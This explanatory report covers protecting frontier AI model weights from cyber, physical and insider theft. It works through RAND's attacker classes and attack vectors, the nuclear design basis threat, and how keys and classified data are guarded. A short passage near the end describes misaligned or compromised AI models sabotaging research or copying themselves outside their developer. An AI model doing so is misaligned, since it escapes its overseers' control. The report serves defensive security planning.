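# Securing AI model weights against combined cyber, physical and insider attacks

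## What model weights are and how they can be stolen

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A system such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on billions of weights and a fairly short program that sets the order of calculations. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from CBS News, describes the weights as representing the model's knowledge. Training adjusts them until the model's answers are good, and the final weights are saved as a file. Weight security means keeping unauthorised people from copying that file. It draws on computer security, physical security and counter-intelligence, because an intruder can get in through the network, the building or the staff. It is hard to know whether defences that work against each of these also work against an adversary who combines them.

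Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a report by RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation that interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report focuses on the weights because they condense costly data, computing power and years of research. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these expenses but still needs the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation), which he may be able to infer from the file itself, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

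The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, take up terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. That is far too much data to memorise or slip into an email, and RAND treats the size as an advantage for defenders, who can watch for or block such a large transfer.

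A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights, and may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. The developer also loses control over how people use the model. When Anthropic found users misusing Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it was able to ban their accounts because the model runs on systems the company oversees. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines has no account to ban. For open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights on purpose, Microsoft and NVIDIA argue in a paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Further training can also weaken the protections trained into the model itself while leaving its performance intact. Both problems apply equally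 to stolen weights. The loss matters less over time in one respect, because the developer goes on to build better models while the stolen one stays as it was on the day of the theft.

### Where the weights lie open

Encryption works well for weights stored on disk or moving between machines, and RAND lists both uses among its more basic measures. But processors calculate with unencrypted numbers, so an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and they then remain readable in its memory. RAND names five settings in which weights need protection, and the readable copy is in a different place in each.

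During training, the weights change at every step and stay unencrypted for the whole run, spread across the memory of a large cluster of processors. Training programs also save snapshots at intervals in case of a crash, and any snapshot written to disk without encryption is another readable copy.

In the next stage, research, staff fine-tune a trained model (train it further on a narrower task) or study how it behaves. The open copy is in the memory of research machines, and often in the experiment's working storage. Researchers like free access to the file, but RAND thinks most uses don't require it, and that an interface that lets people work with the model without reading out its weights would be enough.

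When a company runs a model for its own employees, the weights are unencrypted in the memory of its internal servers. Internal use is probably the easiest kind of use to isolate from the outside world, although the model may be one the company has not yet released.

Weights are harder to protect when a developer offers the model to the public through an interface (an API). Customers send and receive text without access to the weights file, but the servers that answer them must be reachable from the internet and hold readable weights in memory for as long as the service is running. A popular service needs many such servers, and each group has its own copy of the weights. RAND notes that the need for constant availability limits how far a developer can isolate these machines.

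In the last setting, a customer runs the model independently at its own site. The readable copy sits in the memory of hardware that the developer neither owns nor guards. Even excellent security at the developer's own sites will make little difference if the customer's is poor.

Confidential computing is a partial remedy. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which code is running, so the owner of the weights does not have to trust the host machine. This limits exposure to the inside of the chip instead of the machine's whole memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, though RAND judged the technology not ready for production in mid-2024. It also protects only the copies that run on it. RAND warns that a thief can still take the weights from an otherwise well-defended organisation if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

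### Three ways in

RAND catalogues 38 attack vectors, which are specific ways to get closer to the weights, such as stealing a password. These fall into three attack modes, with some overlap.

A cyber attack comes through software and networks. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

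A physical attack relies on access to buildings or hardware. An intruder might enter an office and leave behind what looks like an ordinary cable. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Insider attacks rely on people with authorised access. In the simplest case, an engineer who works with the weights takes a bribe to copy them. An adversary can also extort an employee into copying them or get its own candidate hired to do so.

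Spending more to defend against one type of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another. RAND states that extra investment against malicious code does nothing to prevent a break-in or a bribe.

### Distillation and the theft of know-how

News reports often use "stealing AI" to describe incidents in which nobody took the weights, most commonly distillation. In distillation, a rival asks a model many questions through its public interface and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

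Distillation gives the imitator a different model with some of the original's abilities, and the imitator has to pay to train it. RAND still includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors because it set out to cover mimicry of a model as well as copying. It also lists model extraction, an attempt to reconstruct the weights themselves from the model's responses. Guards and encrypted disks help protect the weight file, but they don't stop these attacks, which use the answers the developer has to send to users. To defend against them, the developer has to look for suspicious patterns of use and limit how much any one account can ask.

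Attackers can also steal research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study published in July 2026 by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Unlike weights, these insights generally do not exist as a single file. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to reveal one. The study lists 44 attack vectors against them and makes compartmentalisation its central principle, so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. A cap on outgoing data could greatly slow the theft of a two-terabyte file, but it would not stop the theft of an insight that fits in a sentence. Someone who steals an insight still needs data and chips to train a model with it.

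A criminal case shows how this kind of theft might look. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced, in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), that it had charged an OpenAI employee with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the National Herald article *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, prosecutors say the man, an engineer, hid a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. The room hosted discussions of sensitive research and proprietary technology. No court has tested the allegations, and the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved. If the prosecutors are right, one person used both an insider's position and a physical device to try to record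 conversations.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express that anyone at the company with access to the code could see the technical details of many company projects (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

### The public record

Two leaks of model weights are well known. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in performance. According to RAND, at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, irreversibly released a model that was then among the world's best. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer, so neither leak seems to have involved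 a break-in.

The International AI Safety Report, a review that scientists from many countries prepare for governments, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

The closest case since then was at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals broke in twice in October 2026, first with stolen internal credentials and then through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Reports differ on what they reached. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, the company's notice of 9 November lists unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. The Russian business magazine Инк also lists model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only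 datasets and "other AI-related data". According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, the intruders reached "partially created" models in the first breach, whereas the DoNews report points to the second.

So it is fair to say that outsiders gained access to some weights, though it is unclear whether they took complete, usable files. The group wanted credentials that it could use to resell access to AI models at the victims' expense, and does not seem to have been after weights. Fireworks deals mainly in open-weight models, so the files were quite possibly customised versions of models that anyone can download. The theft of an unreleased frontier model would be far more serious, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light by early December 2026.

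This offers little reassurance about states, because a theft becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone then discloses it. RAND reports that most intrusions by the best-resourced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but the public learned the figure only two years later, when the Washington Post reported on secret documents. RAND says that judging the threat from detected operations alone would systematically underestimate it.

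Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that some state has already copied a frontier model's weights, and that such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 18%. If the chance of exposure were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%. How strong this evidence is depends almost entirely on how often thieves are found out, and the most capable attackers seem to be found out rarely.

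The record is probably more informative about criminals and activists, because they tend to sell what they take, demand a ransom for it or publish it, all of which attract attention. Fireworks detected its second breach within a day and told the public within about two weeks. A state that wanted a frontier model for its own use would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

Strong defences don't seem to explain the silence either. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. RAND designed the third level to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the two levels above it to stop operations by leading states.

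## How the attackers to be stopped are specified

Each of RAND's five security levels indicates which attackers a company can probably stop, so the levels are only as meaningful as the description of those attackers. A defence's threat set is the adversaries and attacks it has to withstand. RAND warns that without a common threat set, organisations can reach wildly different ideas of what robust security takes.

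Someone writing a threat set can describe the attackers' resources (such as ten skilled people with a million dollars), list the attacks that the defence must stop, or write a scenario in which an adversary with stated abilities attacks a particular target. RAND combines a description of resources with a list of attacks. The American nuclear regulator uses a scenario, which it calls the design basis threat.

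### Attackers by their resources

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation rather than an organisation, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and reserve its OC5 operations for another.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
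| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
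| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

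The names are only examples of who might belong in each class, and RAND uses the definition where the two conflict. The classes mark points on a continuum, so an operation with 30 people and $3 million falls between OC3 and OC4.

In the table, the outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 are all information security people. OC4 and OC5 operations also employ specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, so a single operation has the staff to combine cyber, physical and insider attacks. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A hundred of them at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion, as much as one OC5 operation.

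The scale is very useful because it lets a company state its goal in one line that a policymaker can understand. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes from a non-profit group that works with AI companies on defences against states. It takes its definition of the main adversary almost unchanged from RAND's OC5.

A single scale simplifies the differences between attackers. RAND mentions funding, expertise, size of workforce, existing access and infrastructure, and assumes that all of them rise together, so that each class has every capacity of the classes below it. This assumption seems roughly right for hackers and spies but works badly for insiders.

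A researcher with a grudge may lack money and hacking skill but has access that a crime syndicate does not. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledges that the measures overlap only in part. Its third security level therefore contains measures against both. However, the definition of OC3 lists the two separately and does not describe a syndicate that already has an insider working for it.

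This placement also leaves insiders out of the threat set for a company that aims for the second level (SL2), even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A small AI company might aim for SL2 because it thinks no major crime group would bother with it. It may be right about that, but its own employees could still be a threat.

Budgets can also mislead a defender who uses them to judge whether an attack is worthwhile for an adversary. If a web browser exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop, a state that already has one and uses it against many targets pays much less than that for one more attack. RAND says that capable states routinely stockpile such tools.

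### A list of attacks, with scores

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence (such as bribery and extortion).

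An attack vector made the list if RAND found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real but non-public cases.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) scores 3 for an amateur and 5 from OC3 upwards. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, but 4 for OC3. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

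Each score is the estimated chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company at SL1, the lowest security level, with only the protections any firm can easily get. If the vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. Success means a real step towards the weights, which may be far short of stealing them. The score also depends on whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. An armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4, perhaps more because attackers are unwilling than because they are unable. If so, the score could rise in a war even if attackers' skills stayed the same.

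The scores help decide which protections belong to each security level. A measure against an attack vector is included from the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Measures against bribery therefore start at SL3, and measures against planted job candidates at SL4. The table below applies this rule to the whole list. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A side channel is an unintended leak, such as the radio signals that a machine gives off.

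| Lowest class scoring above 1 | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | Flaws with a published fix; reported flaws without a full fix; social engineering; password cracking; exposed credentials; widening of access already gained; wrong configuration; less secure copies of data; prompts that make a system run code; planted portable devices |
| OC2 | 5 | Individual zero-days; existing flaws in machine-learning software; deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain; compromised services and equipment; compromised outside code |
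| OC3 | 14 | Zero-days at scale; flaws in encryption or authentication; flaws in access control code; secret material that undermines a protocol; weaker alternative logins; distillation; digital access to disconnected networks; eavesdropping; direct physical access; access to devices elsewhere; vendors who hold information; bribery; extortion; access that the organisation itself approves |
| OC4 | 8 | Deliberate backdoors in access control; model extraction; side channels; evasion of physical access control; penetration of hardware security; armed break-in; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation |
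| OC5 | 1 | Military takeover |

RAND lists 12 attack vectors under physical access and human intelligence, and all but one, the planted device, count only for attackers at OC3 or above. A company at one of the two lowest security levels is therefore defended almost entirely against hackers.

The list doesn't settle which attacks must be stopped, even for SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) addresses 31 "high-feasibility" vectors, while 29 score above 1 for OC3 in the 2024 table. The two counts may be based on different criteria, so the difference doesn't prove that RAND has found new attacks.

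### One try and many tries

A rule with a 20% cut-off is less safe than it sounds, because attackers can try again. A vector with a 10% chance of success per operation scores 1, so it adds no security measures to that level. But over 20 independent attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. RAND warns in its notes on the scores that many attempts raise the overall chance of success, but the cut-off applies to a single attempt.

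How far this applies depends on how independent the attempts are. Suppose that 10% means one company in ten has the weakness, and that an attacker who finds it always gets in. An attacker who tries twenty different companies then has an 88% chance of getting into at least one, but twenty tries against a single company still have only a 10% chance of success, because the company either has the weakness or doesn't. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes, since staff and software change and attackers learn from failure. Defenders may also learn from the failed attempts they notice.

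Repetition is a bigger problem for the lower levels than for the higher ones. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3, among them the planted candidate and the armed break-in, and the world has many crime groups. For OC4 only a military takeover scores 1, so at SL4 the rule leaves out almost nothing, however often states try. (RAND's text counts eight vectors that are out of reach up to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. The table has nine, if one includes the takeover.)

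A company also can't use the table to work out its own odds. The scores assume an SL1 victim, so they help to show which protections are needed, but not how often the same attack would succeed once those protections are in place. They don't give the odds of a complete theft, which usually takes several vectors in a row.

The scores also depend on what the attacker wants. When RAND researchers applied the same five classes to research know-how in 2026, experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. When the target is weights, bribery, extortion and the other human intelligence methods all score 1 for the two lowest classes. The gap makes sense because an amateur can learn an idea by talking to a careless researcher but can't get two terabytes of weights that way.

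### How much the experts agreed

The scores draw on 32 interviews: six with government security specialists, six with people from the security industry, fourteen with senior staff at frontier AI companies, four with independent AI experts and two with specialists in insider threats. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND asked them for estimates, showed them provisional scores and brought them together in workshops. It describes the published numbers as a "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of figures. It set aside claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a type of attacker could not do something it had already done.

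The experts differed little on the four categories of ordinary computer security, but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual routes into networks. They disagreed especially about side channels and a ready supply of zero-days. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Most agreed that nobody really knew the answer for attacks specific to AI.

An average score hides disagreement among experts. If half of them think an attack nearly always works and half think it hardly ever does, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had said "about even". A defender should treat these two cases differently because, when experts are divided, some of them probably know something the others don't, and those who know relevant secrets may not be free to explain their reasoning.

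The experts also disagreed most about physical and human attack vectors, where firm numbers matter most for this subject. An adversary who combines hacking with break-ins and insiders is most likely to be a state, and would use those vectors. The OC4 and OC5 scores in those categories are better read as a reason to take an attack seriously than as measured probabilities. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort.

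No list of attack vectors is complete. RAND assumes that some are still unknown to security experts, particularly those available to states, and gives examples of states using new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. Describing attackers by their resources handles this better in principle, because "a thousand people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art" includes whatever those people may have invented. But an auditor can check a defence against each of the 38 listed vectors, and can't check it against attacks nobody has identified. RAND tries to get some of both advantages by adding measures that aren't aimed at any particular vector, such as several layers of defence in case one fails.

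### The nuclear design basis threat

Nuclear power plants in the United States are usually private businesses with private guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the design basis threat to tell them what those guards must be ready to fight. The NRC explains it as a general description of adversaries who might attempt sabotage or the theft of nuclear material. Plants must defend against these adversaries "with high assurance". The design basis threat has been part of the regulations since 1979.

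The current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. It has one version for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could go into a weapon, with nearly identical wording. Each version lists five threats:

- An outside assault, by force, stealth or deception. The attackers may come as one group through one entrance, or as several groups and individuals through several. They have military skills, automatic weapons and explosives, they know which equipment to look for, and they are willing to kill or be killed. They also have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which may be active, such as disabling alarms, or passive, such as giving information.
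- An internal threat.
- A bomb in a land vehicle, which "may be coordinated with an external assault".
- A bomb in a boat, with the same words about coordination.
- A cyber attack.

A plant must protect itself against all five threats, but that doesn't settle which ones it must be able to handle at the same time. The definition of the outside assault includes inside help, so the plant must be able to defeat an armed group with an accomplice on the staff. The bombs may arrive together with the assault. The cyber item is only the words "A cyber attack", with no attributes and no mention of coordination. Under a literal reading, a plant could comply by having guards who can defeat raiders and computer staff who can defeat hackers, without any plan for hackers who disable the cameras as the raiders arrive.

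The public text clearly requires a defence against assault with inside help, but leaves open whether it requires one against assault combined with hacking. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced most of this wording, calls the threat a "composite set of adversary features", which could mean an adversary with all the features at once. However, the 2007 rule added the cyber item and the wording about coordinated bombs together, and did not use the language of coordination for hackers.

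The confidential part may go further than the published rule, which doesn't give the number of attackers or list their weapons. Those details are in separate documents that the regulator shows only to cleared people with a need to know. This secrecy keeps attackers from learning how much force they would need, but it also means the public can't judge whether the plants are adequately prepared.

In 2007, several members of the public wanted nuclear plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. NRC disagreed, pointing out that a US government report had treated that day as four separate but coordinated hijackings. It based its own confidential figure on a statistical study of hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, and on what terrorists' training manuals taught about assaults on guarded sites. NRC staff consider tactics that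 adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. NRC acknowledged that the design basis threat is not a "worst case", because there is no limit to the attacks one can imagine.

NRC left air attack out of the design basis threat, although around 820 of the 919 public comments asked for barriers, such as rings of steel beams and cables, to protect reactors from aircraft. It argued that active defence would need military weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles, and that this is a job for the armed forces, beyond what private guards can reasonably be expected to handle. But it required plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

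A design basis threat is thus partly a forecast of what attackers will do and partly a division of labour between company and state. RAND's scale contains only the forecast. Its list includes military takeover, with a score of 2 for OC5, although no AI company could fight off an army. A threat set for AI could specify whether the government would deal with that, or with a thousand-person intelligence operation, but RAND's does not. Thiergart and colleagues come closer to addressing this by identifying where private security may fall short of the government's and asking whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the state's help.

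A written scenario can also be tested. Since 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has held mock assaults that simulate the design basis threat, according to *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, from the American Nuclear Society.

### Keeping a threat set up to date

Every threat set describes attackers as they were when it was written. NRC has reviewed the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979, and it can change the confidential details without changing the regulation, as long as they stay within the published wording. The published wording changes more slowly. It did not explicitly mention cyber attack until 2007, after Congress had ordered the regulator to consider it. In 2026 NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules, and its chairman said that they had for too long "reflected the threats and technologies of the past".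 He was arguing for the rewrite, which would also save the industry and the regulator a net total of about $45 million to $52 million a year, according to NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026).

RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven of the 38 attacks as ones whose scores it expected to change quickly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI. It did not mark the search for zero-days, although AI systems might take over that kind of skilled, laborious work.

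*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that AI systems able to carry out cyber operations largely by themselves will reduce the labour cost of attacks, and that criminal groups and less capable states will acquire these systems as costs fall. It also expects that states will continue to hold back for fear of escalation.

Cheaper labour matters a great deal on a scale that ranks attackers partly by how many people they have. If "several months" means four, an OC3 operation uses 40 person-months of work and an OC4 operation uses 1,200, or thirty times as much. If AI agents let each member of a ten-person gang do the work of thirty people, the gang would have as much labour as an OC4 operation. It would still lack a state's legal cover, power to intercept communications, and experience of break-ins and recruiting spies, so it would match an OC4 operation at hacking well before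 it did in the other kinds of attack.

Such a gang's hacking might qualify as OC4, although the label "crime syndicate" suggests OC3. The test for OC4 is whether an operation is comparable to one by 100 experienced people with state resources. This definition can still apply after the change, because it compares operations by what they can do. But the belief that a defence against OC3 is enough to stop criminals, which is the part most people remember, becomes outdated.

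The rule for assigning measures could hide the problem, because it adds measures only when a score rises from 1 to 2. Nearly all the hacking vectors already score 2 or more for OC3, so their countermeasures are already in SL3. If AI raised OC3's score for using zero-days at scale from 2 to 4, a gang's chance of success against an average company would rise from 20–40% to 60–80%, but the rule would add nothing to the SL3 list. Defenders would need to strengthen the same measures or aim for a higher level.

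AI systems could also be the attackers. Thiergart and colleagues include models that are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) or that an adversary has compromised, and that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the company. People, time and budget are poor measures of such an attacker, because it starts inside the company and runs on the company's machines. The draft classes these models as a distinct kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to help substantially, but the draft does not yet contain measures designed for this threat.

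## How other high-value digital assets are protected, and why weights are harder

Some organisations have decades of experience in stopping states from stealing valuable data, and they guard cryptographic keys and classified government files especially closely. AI companies can adopt many of these protections, but running a model exposes its weights far more than signing with a key exposes the key, and nobody can revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

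### Keys and the devices that hold them

A cryptographic key is a secret number. Depending on the key's purpose, whoever has it can read encrypted data or sign messages in the owner's name. A strong key may be only 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, so a thief could write it on a slip of paper.

Organisations keep their most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed device that calculates with a key but doesn't give it out. A computer sends the HSM data to sign and receives a signature in return. A hacker who takes over the computer may be able to obtain signatures while in control of it, but shouldn't be able to take the key and use it elsewhere.

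An HSM also has to withstand someone who gets hold of the device itself. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices and software that handle keys. NIST, the standards agency that issues it, sets requirements in eleven areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests. There are four levels, and each includes everything in the level below:

- Level 1 calls for at least one approved algorithm and production-grade components, according to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*. It requires no physical protection, so ordinary software can qualify.
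- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the case. Users must log in under a role, such as operator or administrator.
- Level 3 adds tamper resistance and identity-based authentication, as SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* puts it. The device must check which person is logging in, and it must erase its keys if someone opens the cover.
- Level 4 requires the device to detect an attempt to get in from any direction and erase its keys at once. It must also protect them against abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers can use to cause errors.

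A certificate shows that a laboratory tested a product against these requirements, but certified products have still had serious flaws. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, became "historical" in September 2026. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, existing systems may keep using the older devices, but designers of new systems should plan around FIPS 140-3.

### The internet's root signing key

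The Domain Name System (DNS) translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check that DNS answers are genuine. The signatures form a chain, with the root key signing key at the top. A thief with this key could forge the signatures on which all the others depend.

ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages the key through a function called IANA. The HSMs that hold the key have no network connection. This makes the key harder to use, as NLnet Labs points out in *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, because people have to hold a ceremony whenever it is needed. IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, in Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California. Four are enough because the root key signs only a second set of keys, which the company Verisign owns and uses for everyday signing.

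A ceremony runs roughly as follows, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and, for the equipment, CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023):

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the keys to sign. IANA staff write a script that covers every step of the ceremony.
2. On the day, an administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, since neither may go in alone. A second pair stays in the ceremony room, which must also have two authorised people in it.
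3. Two safe controllers each open one safe. One safe contains the HSMs, and the other contains the smart cards that activate them. Nobody may hold both combinations.
4. The cards are in deposit boxes inside the second safe. Each box needs the administrator's key and the key of a "crypto officer", a member of the internet's technical community who works for neither ICANN nor Verisign.
5. The administrator starts a laptop from a DVD that nobody can alter, connects an HSM and activates it with the cards of three of the site's seven officers.
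6. The laptop reads Verisign's file from a USB stick and displays a fingerprint of it as 32 English words. A Verisign employee, whose identity and employment the staff have checked, reads the words out from Verisign's own copy, and everyone compares them with the screen.
7. The HSM signs the keys for the coming quarter, and the administrator saves the result on a USB stick.
8. The administrator deactivates the HSM, and the equipment goes back into the safes in sealed, numbered bags.

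The PIN for the smart cards used with the DNS root zone's key signing key (KSK) is 11223344, and IANA publishes it in the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). This does little harm because the protection comes from where the cards are kept and how many people it takes to reach them. The minimum attendance numbers in IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* add up to thirteen people, including an outside auditor. IANA also broadcasts the key ceremonies and publishes their scripts, logs and camera footage.

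The signing is quick. IANA scheduled four and a half hours for the ceremony on 12 November 2026, but the logs listed in *Root KSK Ceremony 63* show that the signing program started four times within about fourteen minutes. Much of the afternoon is for getting the key out safely, checking what it will sign and putting it away.

IANA also keeps encrypted backups in case its HSMs fail. It splits the decryption key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Seven more outsiders each hold one share, in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and must prove once a year that they still have it.

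If an adversary has a 10% chance of getting any one share, and the seven attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least five is about 0.018%, or one in 5,700. The adversary would also need the encrypted backup from the safe. A weakness common to all seven holders, such as a flaw in their smart cards, would make getting five shares much more likely. The five-share threshold also means IANA can lose any two shares and still recover its key.

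### Classified government data

Classified files are in some ways a better comparison. They can be large, many people have to read them, and a government can't revoke a secret once a foreign state has learned it.

The American rules for computers that hold such files start from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures, or "controls", grouped into families such as access control and personnel security. Separate baselines specify which controls a given system needs. FedRAMP High is the baseline for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data, where a breach could be catastrophic. CNSSI 1253 selects controls from the same catalogue for national security systems, including classified ones. It rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, so a system can have very strict secrecy requirements even if a day's outage would do little harm.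 Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's level for cloud services that hold data classified up to Secret, draws on both baselines and adds military requirements.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for AI as an overlay on SP 800-53, so it lists only what is new or different, across ten families of controls. They expect a company to need most of the controls in the existing high-security baselines as well, and plan to map Impact Level 6 to their own requirements in a later version. A company that met Impact Level 6 would therefore have a good start on SL5 but would still need the new measures, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

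Governments limit the damage from a single spy by dividing secrets into compartments, so that each person sees only a part. This works less well for weights. A developer can split a model across several chips, so that a thief who copied one chip's contents would get only a fragment. But the model needs all its parts to run, so the complete set is always present in the same system.

### Comparing keys with weights

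| | Root signing key | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,048 bits (256 bytes) | Terabytes |
| Machines that need it | A few HSMs at two sites | Many servers, with many copies |
| Frequency of use | Usually four times a year | Continuous |
| People involved | About thirteen at a time, none of whom can read the key | Researchers, engineers and operators, some of whom may be able to read the file |
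| After a theft | The owner can replace and revoke it | The owner can't disable the copy |

An HSM is practical because a signature is a small calculation. A language model does an enormous number of calculations for every token, so a sealed box for weights would have to contain the AI chips themselves. Confidential computing is a step towards this. But Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models, while the upper levels of FIPS 140-3 focus mainly on those attacks.

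The number of machines matters even if each one is very secure. If every device has an independent 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is about 0.4% with four devices and 63% with 1,000. The real figure could be higher or lower, because identical servers tend to share flaws and one server may not hold a complete model. Still, a defence that is good enough for a few HSMs may not be good enough for a data centre.

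Constant use is harder to design around. The root key can stay in a safe because Verisign uses separate keys for the daily signing. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to sell access to a weaker model and keep its best one in isolation. That may become more attractive, since Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the company. But the isolated model would still run all day on many chips, so its weights would be much more exposed than a key in a safe.

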